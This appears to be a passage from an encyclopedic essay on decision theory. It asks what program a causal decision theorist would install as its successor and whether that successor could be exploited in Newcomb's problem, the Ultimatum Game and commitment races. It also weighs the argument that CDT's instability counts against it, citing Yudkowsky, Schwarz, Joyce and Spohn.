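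The code an agent shows must also be the code it runs. An agent that could show its twin a FairBot while running a defector would get 3 from a twin that had installed FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can make such changes undetected and don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program instead of reading it has the same weakness, because a program can pass every test and behave differently on untested inputs.

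Checks don't have to be perfect, however. Suppose the twin is certain to have installed FairBot and would detect a disguised defector with probability v. The agent's expected payoff is v × 1 + (1 − v) × 3 = 3 − 2v if it installs a disguised defector, and 2 if it installs an honest FairBot. A CDT agent therefore installs the honest program if v is above 0.5.

Critch and colleagues argue that enough transparency may often be available. To settle on a Nash equilibrium, players need some way of knowing what the others will do, such as discussion or inspection, and they could often use the same means to reveal commitments. This argument is more convincing for games with several equilibria than for the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can predict defection from the payoffs alone.

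### Predictors who saw only the original code

Readable new code makes no difference to an agent who never reads it, such as an Omega who uses the 6am scan, a retro blackmailer who has only the original code, or a distant reasoner whom no signal can reach.

If Omega has not yet filled the boxes, though, the CDT agent has a reason to send its new code. If it expects Omega to leave the opaque box empty based on the 6am scan, it would pay up to $999,000 at 7am for Omega to use the new code instead, because it could then install a program that takes one box and get $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. Once Omega has filled the opaque box or left it empty, the agent would pay nothing.

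## Whether the successor is well defined and whether rivals can exploit it

In 2018 Yudkowsky argued on Facebook with Michael Cohen, who had claimed that a superintelligent AI with the right values would almost certainly turn out well even if it started with CDT. A later forum comment reproduces the exchange. Cohen expected such an AI to replace itself with something unexploitable before any dangerous rival appeared. Yudkowsky replied that it would install Son-of-CDT, and that an LDT agent could take nearly all the gains from any bargain with that successor. Cohen doubted that "Son-of-CDT" specifies a particular program.

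### One rule, many programs

Yudkowsky holds that CDT agents would tend to converge on the same algorithm, and that this algorithm is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen answers that the successor could be almost anything, because the best program to install depends on which agents the CDT agent expects to meet.

Much of this disagreement goes away once one separates the rule for selecting a program from the program selected. Every CDT agent uses the same rule, the expected-utility comparison derived earlier. The winning program depends on the agent's utilities, its credences at t and which programs it can write. Similarly, under CDT one traveller should carry an umbrella and another should leave it at home if they have heard different forecasts, and nobody concludes from this that CDT is two theories.

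Yudkowsky's side can claim that the successors of different CDT agents can share an algorithm as well as a rule. As described earlier, a CDT agent can install a general program that stores the agent's utilities and credences and works out the best act for each history. Two CDT agents that expect to interact with different kinds of agents could install the same program with different stored data, and their successors would then behave differently.

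This works as long as other agents care only about what the successor does. The general program can cope with the predictor who favours alphabetizers by alphabetizing on that one occasion. But suppose she is stricter and pays only agents that make all their decisions alphabetically. Let u be the probability that she will read the new code and then offer the boxes, and let L be the expected loss from alphabetizing every other decision. An alphabetizer gets $1,000,000 from her and anybody else gets $1,000, so the CDT agent installs the alphabetizer if

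u × 999,000 > L

If L is $50,000, the threshold is just over 5%. An agent that puts u at 1% installs the general program, while one that puts it at 10% installs the alphabetizer. The two agents have the same values and follow the same rule, but the alphabetizer doesn't calculate consequences or check which correlations arose before the change.

Cohen is therefore right that no program is the best successor in every environment. Yudkowsky's claim holds for a narrower class of problems, which Arbital calls "fair" by the standard of functional decision theory. In these problems, payoffs may depend on anything the agent does or would do, but not on how its code chooses the act. Son-of-CDT is usually described as a program that takes downstream correlations into account and ignores upstream ones, and that description applies to this class. Even there, several programs may tie for best.

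### Different versions of CDT

Saying that the successor is as well defined as CDT does not fully specify it, because CDT has several versions. In some, the agent uses its initial estimate of how the world is. In others, the agent notices which act it is inclined towards, treats that as evidence and recalculates.

One of Arbital's examples separates them. An agent facing Newcomb's problem pays 50% tax on its winnings unless it pays a fee of $900, which makes them tax-free. Its payoffs from taking both boxes are:

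| | Omega expected one box | Omega expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 |
| Both boxes, fee | $1,000,100 | $100 |

Taking one box is worse in each column, with or without the fee, so any CDT agent takes both. Paying the fee is better if the probability that the opaque box is full exceeds 0.0008. Suppose Omega has used a 6am scan and the agent must write its instruction into the new code at 7am. Two thirds of previous boxes were full. An agent that sticks to the two-thirds estimate writes "take both and pay the fee", expects about $667,000 and gets $100. An agent that first observes its own inclination to take both boxes concludes that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, does not pay the fee and gets $500.

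The self-observing version has its own problem, which Gibbard and Harper illustrated with a man who must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted his choice and will wait for him in that city. If the man leans towards Aleppo, he has evidence that Death will be there, so he prefers Damascus, and then he has evidence that Death will be in Damascus. A CDT agent choosing between two programs, one for each city, could switch back and forth in the same way if Death had based the prediction on the agent's old code. Some causal decision theorists let the agent randomise to stop this. In such cases, "what a CDT agent would install" is undefined until we specify which version of CDT the agent follows.

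### The argument for a full LDT successor

An argument on the online forum LessWrong leads to a different conclusion, even for ordinary environments. In it, a CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can keep control, hand over to the successor described earlier, or hand over to a full LDT program that makes no exception for correlations formed before the change. The full LDT program would collect more money from predictors who used the old code and could therefore make more paperclips, so the agent should install it.

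Agents that install full LDT end up richer in those problems. But a CDT agent choosing code treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, so it expects the full LDT program to give up $1,000 each time it takes only the opaque box.

When another forum user objected on these lines, the argument's proponent agreed, explaining that they had mistakenly assumed that creating a successor would force Omega to predict again and refill the box. In that case the new code would cause the prediction, and the usual successor would take one box as well. The proponent had also suggested that an agent might refuse to bind itself to LDT but still build an LDT successor. A CDT agent has no reason to make this distinction, because it judges both acts by their effects.

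A CDT agent could still choose full LDT for other reasons. Let n be the expected number of Newcomb problems in which the successor will know that the predictor used the old code. Full LDT costs 1,000 × n dollars by the CDT agent's reckoning. Let k be the amount the agent saves because full LDT is simpler. The usual successor has to keep track of where everybody's information about it came from, and full LDT doesn't. Finally, let b be the probability that somebody will read the new code and give the agent a benefit worth B only if it runs full LDT. The agent installs full LDT if

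k + b × B > 1,000 × n

If n is 3 and simplicity saves $500, the saving is too small to justify installing full LDT. A 1% chance of meeting a trading partner who deals only with full LDT agents, and whose business is worth $1,000,000, raises the left side to $10,500, against $3,000 on the right. The agent then installs full LDT for causal reasons, because the partner reads its code after the change.

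In Newcomb's problem n may well be small. The usual successor already takes one box unless the chance that the predictor read the new code is below one in a thousand, so the two programs differ only when the successor is almost certain that the predictor used the old code. Full LDT can lose much more in other problems. In retro blackmail, a program that refuses to pay adds $50 million to the expected loss if the agent is sure that the virus is coming, as much as full LDT would lose in 50,000 Newcomb problems. Full LDT could also turn out to be the more complex program, since nobody has a general method for the logical counterfactuals it needs. The LessWrong argument therefore describes what CDT agents would do in some environments, but gives no general reason for them to install LDT.

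### The Ultimatum Game

Yudkowsky's claim about exploitation concerns the Ultimatum Game, in which two players have one chance to divide $10. The Proposer offers the Responder a share. If the Responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, but if he refuses, neither gets anything.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* presents the game as a model of trade without a market price. Suppose the only seller in town values her car at $5,000 and the only buyer values it at $8,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have a gain of $3,000 to divide. A buyer who offers $5,300 and refuses to go higher is offering the seller 10% of that gain, like a Proposer who offers $1 out of $10.

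A CDT Responder accepts $1, because refusing would leave it with nothing. An LDT Proposer that can predict this offers $1 and keeps $9. As Responder, the LDT agent adopts a policy of refusing anything below $9. The CDT Proposer works out that a lower offer would get it nothing, so it offers $9 and keeps $1. The LDT agent gets $9 in either role, or $9.99 (Yudkowsky's figure) if the players can divide the money to the cent.

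Cohen suggested that a CDT agent could anticipate this and replace itself first. Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't help. The CDT agent considers installing a program that never offers more than $5, and it predicts that the LDT agent will refuse $5 from that program too. Holding the refusal fixed, it expects nothing from a firm successor and a cent from one that offers enough to be accepted, so it installs the latter. The LDT agent refuses low offers because it has worked out in advance that the CDT agent will reason this way. According to Yudkowsky, the CDT agent can't treat its own computation as controlling the refusal, because its physical act of writing code doesn't cause the refusal, and each later successor has the same limitation.

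### Whether the refusal is credible

Suppose the CDT agent can install either a firm successor, which never offers more than $5, or a pliant one, which offers whatever the LDT agent demands. The LDT agent will read the successor's code before the two agents play. Each cell lists the successor's payoff first.

| | LDT agent never takes less than $9.99 | LDT agent takes $5 from a firm successor |
|---|---|---|
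| Firm successor | $0, $0 | $5, $5 |
| Pliant successor | $0.01, $9.99 | $0.01, $9.99 |

An LDT agent that already faces a firm successor loses $5 by refusing. Refusal can pay only if CDT agents foresee it and are therefore less likely to install firm successors. Let g be the CDT agent's credence at t that the LDT agent will give way after reading the firm code. The firm successor is worth $5 × g and the pliant one is worth $0.01, so the CDT agent installs the firm one if g is above 0.002. Yudkowsky's outcome therefore requires the CDT agent to be more than 99.8% sure that the LDT agent won't give way.

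A smaller demand is easier to enforce. If the LDT agent demands $9, the pliant successor keeps $1, and the CDT agent installs it unless g exceeds 0.2. If the demand is $7.50, that threshold rises to 0.5.

The LDT agent also needs most CDT agents to yield. Let c be the proportion of CDT agents that install firm successors despite the threat. Demanding $9.99 from everybody earns (1 − c) × $9.99 on average, while accepting even splits earns $5, so the demand earns more only if c is below about one half. If CDT agents are at all unsure about the LDT agent's policy, nearly all of them will install firm successors, and the LDT agent will earn almost nothing from the demand.

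Threats that do active harm work differently. Arbital adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, a nuclear attack that leaves both players with −100, and lets the LDT agent move second. The LDT agent attacks unless the CDT agent cooperates, and defects if it does. A CDT agent that is sure of this cooperates and gets 0, while the LDT agent gets 3. Now suppose a firm successor always defects. It gets 1 if the LDT agent gives way and defects too, and −100 if the LDT agent attacks, so it is worth

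g × 1 − (1 − g) × 100 = 101 × g − 100

This beats 0 only when g is above about 99%. The CDT agent surrenders here even if it thinks the LDT agent is very probably bluffing. The threat is also risky for the LDT agent, which would do better accepting mutual defection if more than about 2% of successors stood firm.

The Ultimatum Game thus gives Yudkowsky's claim less support than he suggests. If the CDT agent knows that the rival will refuse, its successor pays, and no later generation will want to change that. But the rival can take almost everything only if the agent is nearly certain that the rival will stick to its policy of refusing, even though each refusal costs the rival money.

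Yudkowsky's description of the LDT agent as having already simulated the CDT agent's choice also gives the CDT agent an opening. As Cooper and colleagues argue about Newcomb's problem, an agent that may be inside such a simulation has a causal reason to influence it. Suppose the LDT agent demands $9.99 only if the simulated agent installs a pliant successor, and otherwise accepts $5. Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulated one, and suppose that it cares about the real agent's money and expects the other instance to install a pliant successor. Installing a firm one then gains $4.99 if the agent is simulated and loses $0.01 if it is real:

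4.99 × s − 0.01 × (1 − s) = 5 × s − 0.01

This is positive when s is above 0.002. The reply fails if the LDT agent reasons about the old code without running it, or if it would refuse low offers whatever the simulation showed.

### How a rival would recognise a successor

Cohen also asked how the LDT agent would decide whom to exploit. If it exploits every agent that came into existence after a CDT agent, it exploits everybody, because some humans have already followed CDT. He asked whether an LDT agent would also get only a cent if its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT. If the LDT agent treats some later agents fairly, the CDT agent will notice and install one of those.

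Yudkowsky answered that the LDT agent would be dealing with a particular algorithm, not with its ancestors. This answers the part of Cohen's objection about ancestors but not the rest. If the LDT agent decides whom to exploit by reading the new code, the CDT agent can choose code that the LDT agent won't exploit. To prevent this, the LDT agent has to consider where the code came from.

A better answer for Yudkowsky's side avoids labels. An LDT agent that meets a firm program can ask whether its own policy of refusing would have made such programs less common. Refusing discourages people from installing these programs if they do so because they expect LDT agents to give way, but it gains nothing if the designer never considered LDT agents. Arbital makes this distinction between a robot designed to demand $9 and a field that happens to yield an "unfair" amount of grain. Refusing the grain would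 be foolish, but against the robot Arbital recommends offering $9 at most 55% of the time, so that the robot averages no more than $4.95 and nobody gains by building one instead of agreeing to an even split.

The online post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses the same distinction against LDT. In its version of the game, each player names a whole number of dollars, at least one, and both get what they named if the total is no more than $10. An LDT agent facing a rock with "$9" painted on it names $1, so the rock gets $9. If an agent turns itself into such a rock to get the $9, the LDT agent refuses to name $1. An LDT agent that takes the rock's place against another LDT agent can expect at most $5.

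The post generalises this into a proof that no agent does best in every problem. Take any agent X. If X always names $1 against the rock, then the rock gets $9 in the game against X, while a second X averages at most $5, by symmetry. If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, then X averages less than $1 in that game, and an agent that always names $1 does better. In the comments, one defender of LDT replies that a game against an opponent that gives way to rocks but not to imitators isn't fair, because the payoff depends on how the player came to choose $9. That is a reasonable defence of LDT, but a defender of CDT can likewise say that a game is unfair if the rival refuses an offer because of who wrote the Proposer's code.

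Linda Linsefors, who joined the 2018 discussion, pointed out that the LDT agent needs some way to learn a successor's history. A successor could hide its origin, pretend that it had always followed LDT, or leave its rivals unsure. Suppose an LDT agent can't tell CDT successors, which would pay $9.99 if pressed, from other LDT agents, which never offer more than $5. If h is the proportion of CDT successors, demanding $9.99 from everybody earns an average of $9.99 × h. This is better than accepting $5 only if h is above about one half, so successors are safe as long as they are a minority of the agents that the LDT agent can't tell apart.

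A CDT agent has a causal reason to pay for such concealment, since what rivals learn after t is an effect of what it does at t. If hiding turns an expected cent into $5, it is worth up to $4.99 per game. But hiding doesn't work against a rival that already has the old code and a record of who installed what. It also becomes harder if genuine LDT agents can easily prove their origins, because they would then have a reason to do so, and a rival could treat any agent that offered no proof as a CDT successor.

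Cohen's other reply was that the first superintelligent AI could prevent anybody from building a rival. He added that an AI unable to do this would not be safe enough anyway, so LDT would bring no further benefit. He admitted that relying on this reply would concede a lot, since it leaves open whether the successor would lose to a rival it did meet. An AI also can't prevent rivals that already exist beyond its reach. Yudkowsky accepted the weaker claim that CDT might be tolerable in a first AI with one limited task, if it thought only about a narrow range of things and couldn't freely rewrite itself.

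### Races to commit

If a firm successor can win by committing before its rival, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences and don't care how a threat came about. These agents make threats when they expect others to yield, and they yield to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

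Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which the agents learn about each other's commitments and make their own, not to clock time. Suppose a CDT agent installs its successor at 7am, and programmers build an LDT agent at noon. If the CDT agent had worked out at 7am that the LDT agent would refuse $5, it will have installed a successor that gives in, and the LDT agent wins. If the CDT agent hadn't thought about LDT agents, it may have installed a successor that doesn't give in, and the LDT agent has to respond to a commitment that its policy could not have discouraged.

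Publishing a firm program early helps only if the rival responds to it. If an LDT agent yields to early commitments, it gives everyone a reason to commit early. If it ignores them all, it will sometimes refuse to yield to a successor whose designer knew nothing about the LDT agent, and both will get nothing. A CDT agent can protect itself to some extent by committing before it studies its rivals, but it then has to commit when it has the least information.

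Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to resist and punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a reasonable demand, and when they meet years later, their resolutions lock them into a war. In a milder version, from the Ultimatum Game, one player never offers more than $5 and the other never accepts less than $5.50, so they always end up with nothing.

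Yudkowsky's informal proposal for bargaining between LDT agents, which Arbital describes, is meant to soften such clashes. A Responder that considers $5 fair accepts any offer of at least $5 and accepts a lower offer q with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The Responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time. The Proposer then averages just under $5, so it gains nothing by offering less than $5, but most deals still go through. If the Responder thought $5.50 was fair, the formula would use 4.5 in place of 5, and the Responder would accept $5 about 90% of the time. The players would then lose about a tenth of their deals over a 50-cent disagreement, instead of all of them.

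Son-of-CDT could follow this policy towards any rival that reads its new code, because the policy would causally affect that rival's offers. It would then bargain just as an LDT agent does, and could expect about the same treatment from rivals that don't know its history. But nobody has derived the policy from first principles. According to Arbital, no formal solution exists for bargaining between two LDT agents, each of which wants the other to have to accept its commitment.

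Later attempts have not settled the matter. An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI ("ASI") could resist a rival's commitments by not simulating the rival until it had made its own. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but kept a weaker claim that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk still linked to Kokotajlo's post in a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

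## Whether wanting to change counts against causal decision theory

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors or copies of itself would give up CDT because its own calculations favor doing so. Proponents of LDT take this as evidence that CDT is the wrong theory of rational choice. A defender of CDT can agree that the agent should change but deny that this shows anything about which acts are rational.

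### The argument from instability

1. An agent that follows the correct theory of rational choice would keep following it if it could choose any theory.
2. A CDT agent that expects Newcomblike problems would choose to follow something else.
3. So CDT is not the correct theory.

The derivation of Son-of-CDT supports line 2, at least for agents that value a decision procedure only for its results. Most of the dispute is about line 1, the stability requirement.

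Arbital defends the requirement on the grounds that LDT uses one rule both for acting now and for choosing a procedure for one's future self, while CDT treats these as separate subjects with conflicting answers. The primer compares the CDT agent, which pays for a threat against itself and later pays to remove it, with people who pay $1 to throw a switch and another $1 to throw it back. Behavioural economists regard such people as irrational. Many of the first proponents of LDT were used to thinking about programs, and a program that would replace itself as soon as it could looks badly designed to a programmer.

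Yudkowsky and Soares add that agents following functional decision theory (FDT) never need to bind themselves, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act. They also use the CDT agent's own preferences against a common defence of two-boxing, which says that one-boxing, like abstaining in the smoking lesion problem, gives up a sure gain for the sake of good news. Before the prediction is made, a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box, but it would never accept one not to smoke, so it doesn't treat the two problems alike when it plans.

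A causal decision theorist can explain, without giving up two-boxing, why it is worth committing in advance to take one box but not to abstain from smoking. Only the commitment to take one box has a useful effect, because it can influence the prediction. Once the prediction has been made, taking one box does no more good than abstaining from smoking.

### Envying someone's options

The best-known reply to the argument predates LDT and comes from the philosopher James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Arbital quotes. In it, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the account of everyone likely to refuse an extra $1,000. Irene refused the $1,000 and is rich. Rachel, who follows CDT, took it and got nothing else. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type who refuses.

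Rachel can wish she were Irene's type of person without conceding that she should have acted differently. People of Irene's type choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel had to choose between nothing and $1,000. Rachel would like to have had Irene's options, but she thinks that Irene chose the worse of her two options and that she herself chose the better of hers.

Derek Parfit had made a more general point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, and since threats no longer influence him, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, even though it makes the man act irrationally. Parfit concluded that a theory of rationality can be correct even if it implies that people should sometimes make themselves irrational.

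If Omega pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief may be worthwhile even though it is false. Likewise, if someone offered a large enough payment for abandoning a decision theory, its followers would abandon it even if it were correct. The stability requirement is therefore false unless it excludes such payments.

Rachel's case may still differ from these. Joyce says that she can do nothing now to alter her type. Arbital replies that her type is just the output of her decision algorithm, which she is computing now. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a deterministic agent's physical act is as fixed as its algorithm's output, so any objection to the idea that the agent controls the output also applies to the act. This is a good answer to the charge that LDT agents are deluded about what they control. It doesn't show that Rachel is wrong, because even in a deterministic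 world she can distinguish what her act causes from what is only correlated with it.

### The best act and the best procedure to build

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes two questions that the stability requirement conflates: which act is best for an agent in its present situation, and which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime.

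Schwarz uses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes to argue that an engineer can be right to build an agent that chooses wrongly. If the predictor is reliable, agents that always take one box end up far richer on average than agents that always take both, so the engineer should build a one-boxer. But once an agent can see the boxes, it gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether the second box contains $1,000,000 or nothing. Schwarz thinks the agent should take both for this reason. He also thinks that somebody who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay. People known to refuse may seldom face blackmail, but this person already does. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

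The engineer's answer also depends on the environment. If someone is going to punish FDT agents, the engineer should build something else, but nobody would conclude from this alone that FDT is false.

Schwarz adds that an engineer can often get the desired behaviour by changing what the agent wants. In his prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner serves 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10 years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if she cares about the sentence of the other prisoner, her clone, as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, her silence reduces the total from 10 years to 2, and if the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. Silence is never worse, so she can stay silent and still follow CDT.

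This creates a gap in line 2 of the argument. An agent could keep CDT and change its values instead, for example so that it cares above all about following Son-of-CDT's policy. Either way, it would not keep both CDT and its present values. Schwarz's own proposal is more modest, since his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He accepts this because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

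### Planning and acting

A defender of Rachel has to accept that the best plan may contain acts that are wrong when the time comes to do them. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defends this view using a puzzle from Arif Ahmed, a critic of CDT. In the puzzle, a transparent box is empty, and an opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

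| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", whatever the prediction was. Taking one box and betting "wrong" also always pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". A CDT agent choosing a complete plan therefore has a reason to reject each plan that includes betting "right". But when the time comes to bet, the agent is almost certain that the prediction was right, so it bets "right".

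Schwarz replies that an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma would do better if both cooperated, but he doesn't think this makes it irrational for either to defect. Under his preferred version of CDT, the agent takes one box, bets "right" and can expect $125.

The example also gives reason to doubt that an agent's plans show what is wrong with its acts. The agent initially estimates that binding itself to take both boxes and bet "wrong" would raise its payoff from $125 to $175. But the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this, and the agent would lose $25. A CDT agent that takes account of its own inclinations would not settle on that plan. Schwarz calculates that it would end up undecided between plans, a state worth $75, less than the $125 it gets by choosing one step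 at a time. The wish to bind oneself also comes from a CDT calculation, so somebody who distrusts CDT's advice about boxes has no obvious reason to trust its advice about plans.

A proponent of LDT can answer that the argument doesn't depend on such trust. It only has to show that CDT's judgements conflict with each other, and the puzzle is another example of this. So the question is whether judgements made at different times have to agree.

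Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, discuss a similar question about credences. Bayesians usually argue that a person's credences should fit together over time because the person will otherwise suffer for it. But a group whose members disagree can suffer in the same way, and that doesn't generally oblige the members to agree. Easwaran and Stern conclude that people are under no general rational pressure to cohere over time, though they are in particular cases. If the same is true of preferences, one agent making both judgements isn't enough to show that CDT is at fault. CDT's critics need a reason specific to the case, and the best they have is that the agent's utilities stay the same and the agent learns nothing unexpected.

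However, treating one's future self as a stranger can lead to worse outcomes by one's own values. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that values getting fit at $1,000,000 and each skipped visit to the gym at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. If a CDT agent thinks that going today won't make it more likely to go next week, it skips today, and it never gets fit. An FDT agent treats every week's choice as the same decision and goes. The contrast is less sharp for people, because going today helps to form a habit, and a CDT agent counts that as an effect.

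### Problems that reward only behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to agents with accurate beliefs and to the "fair" problems described earlier, which reward agents for what they do and not for how they reason. With these restrictions, the stability requirement is that an agent that follows the correct theory and expects only fair problems would keep following it.

This restriction excludes the payment for believing that Paris is in Ohio and the predictor who pays alphabetizers. It keeps Newcomb's problem, but also Parfit's robber case. The robber only cares whether the threat would make the man open the safe, so a man who would keep it shut for some other reason would be equally protected. Parfit thinks the man benefits from being irrational, while a proponent of LDT would say that a rational man could refuse without taking a drug to make himself irrational. The restriction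 therefore removes the easy counterexamples to the stability requirement, but the two sides still disagree about the rest.

Schwarz objects that this notion of fairness is tailored to FDT. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. Arbital itself says that each theory has its own class of fair problems. For CDT, these are problems whose results depend only on the agent's physical act, not on predictions of it or other correlations. A CDT agent does as well as anyone in those problems and has no reason to change. Every theory may pass the stability test on problems chosen to suit it.

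The usual reply is that the LDT class is wider, since LDT agents also do well in the ordinary problems that suit CDT. That is nearly true, but Arbital gives an exception. Suppose Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up a certain $20 bill, but not if the CDT algorithm's is. A CDT agent picks up the bill and considers the problem fair, because it calculates that an LDT agent would cause exactly the same results by picking it up.

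Requiring payoffs to depend only on behaviour is not enough to make a problem fair either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine somebody who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how an agent acts, yet the FDT agent is always punished and a CDT agent may not be. They consider the problem unfair and would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of itself. But they have no general method for constructing such counterparts, and they list a formal definition of fairness among the open problems for their theory.

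The restricted requirement is more plausible than the original, but it can't persuade someone who doesn't already think a rational agent should do well against predictors. An independent definition of fairness that counted Newcomb's problem as fair would change this.

### Stability is not enough

Some bad theories are stable. Arbital's example is the rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. A follower of this rule who is offered a choice between Alphabetical, Causal and Logical Decision Theory keeps Alphabetical. Similarly, Arbital notes, accurate maps of a city agree with each other, but agreement alone doesn't make maps accurate.

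Son-of-CDT is a more serious example. It is also stable in problems where payoffs depend only on behaviour, yet it takes both boxes when the predictor relied on the agent's old code, and it pays the retro blackmailer. No proponent of LDT regards it as the correct theory. If the argument from instability works, it rules out both CDT and EDT, since EDT's followers would install Son-of-EDT. But it gives no reason to prefer LDT to Son-of-CDT. For that, proponents of LDT appeal to the results that agents get.

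The evidence that FDT is stable is informal. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that, as far as they know, it is stable in fair problems. They test it on a smaller version of counterfactual blackmail, in which the threat arrives by letter, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000. The agent refuses even after receiving the letter. It doesn't want to switch to CDT for this one decision, because it expects that agents willing to do so would receive more letters.

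Schwarz's Procreation case shows that an agent may be content with its theory and still do badly. A man who follows FDT knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. He values existing, even miserably, and reasons that if FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so he has them. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a better life. The FDT agent doesn't want to change places, because he thinks he owes his existence to the theory that makes him miserable. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that a perfect correlation between father's and son's choices would require an endless line of ancestors, each miserable for the same reason. Schwarz answered that he had an imperfect correlation in mind.

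### Whether the dividing moment is arbitrary

Arbital also directs its complaint about simplicity at the procedure a CDT agent would install. Son-of-CDT treats a scan made at 8am differently from one made at 6am, only because 7am was the agent's first chance to rewrite itself. The primer compares this with a theory of evidence that tells people to weigh every claim carefully except those made by Fred from accounting, which they should simply believe.

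The comparison is unfair to the CDT agent at 7am. The dividing moment follows from what an act at 7am can affect, and neither 7am nor Newcomb's problem is part of CDT itself. Similarly, a flood wall finished in March protects a town only from later floods, and nobody thinks this shows a flaw in the engineers' reasoning.

The comparison fits the successor better. At noon the successor can't affect either scan, because both are in the past, yet it one-boxes for the predictor with the 8am scan and two-boxes for the other. By CDT's standard it should take both boxes from each predictor, and by LDT's standard only one from each. Only its history explains why it meets neither standard. That would be a serious objection to Son-of-CDT as the correct theory of rational choice. But a causal decision theorist can regard it as a tool that was worth building at 7am, like Parfit's drug, and needn't defend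 its choices at noon.

### Repairing the causal model

A third position is that the rule of choosing by consequences is right but causal decision theorists have applied it to the wrong model. If so, an agent with the right model doesn't need to change, and line 2 of the argument is false. There is no sharp line between repairing CDT and replacing it. Schwarz remarks that if Yudkowsky and Soares mean that the box would be full if the agent took only that box, then FDT is a special case of CDT as several of CDT's founders understood it. The simulation reply repairs CDT by correcting the model, but it only covers predictors who run a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality.

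*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) proposes a repair that doesn't require simulation. Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to find the complaint that predictors reward irrationality "self-pitying". The usual causal graph has a variable for the act but none for the decision behind it. Spohn adds a decision variable, which represents the beliefs, desires and intention that cause the act, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph.

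He introduces it with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers somebody $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that causes a few hours' illness. A brain scanner checks the intention. The money doesn't depend on drinking the toxin, so a person who decides at noon has no reason to drink it, and anyone who foresees this can't form the intention. In Spohn's graph, the person decides before midnight, and this decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink then brings $10,000 and a few hours' illness, so a CDT agent decides to drink, and at noon it does so without reconsidering.

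Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the agent's decision comes before the prediction and causes both the prediction and the act, so that every arrow points forward in time. When Spohn removes the decision from the graph, an arrow from the act to the prediction remains, which he interprets as a trace of their common cause, not as backwards causation. With a reliable predictor, the expected payoffs then match those in the EDT calculation, and one-boxing is better. Spohn doesn't treat every correlation this way. He recommends smoking if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, but if the desire itself causes cancer, he recommends not having the desire, and so not smoking.

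Spohn's account has a difficulty with timing. People in Newcomb's problem seem to decide in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn has to say that a rational person was committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this by deliberating, just as people who have never considered the matter believe that no polar bears live in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. He also says that nobody knows the general decision rule for reflexive models, though he thinks cases with a single decision don't need one.

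The repair also doesn't apply to a distant reasoner who happens to think like the agent. However early the agent decides, its decision doesn't cause the other's, so the two must share some earlier cause. Spohn agrees that two-boxing is rational in a graph of this kind by the philosopher Ellery Eells, in which an earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. By the same reasoning, the agent should defect against the distant reasoner.

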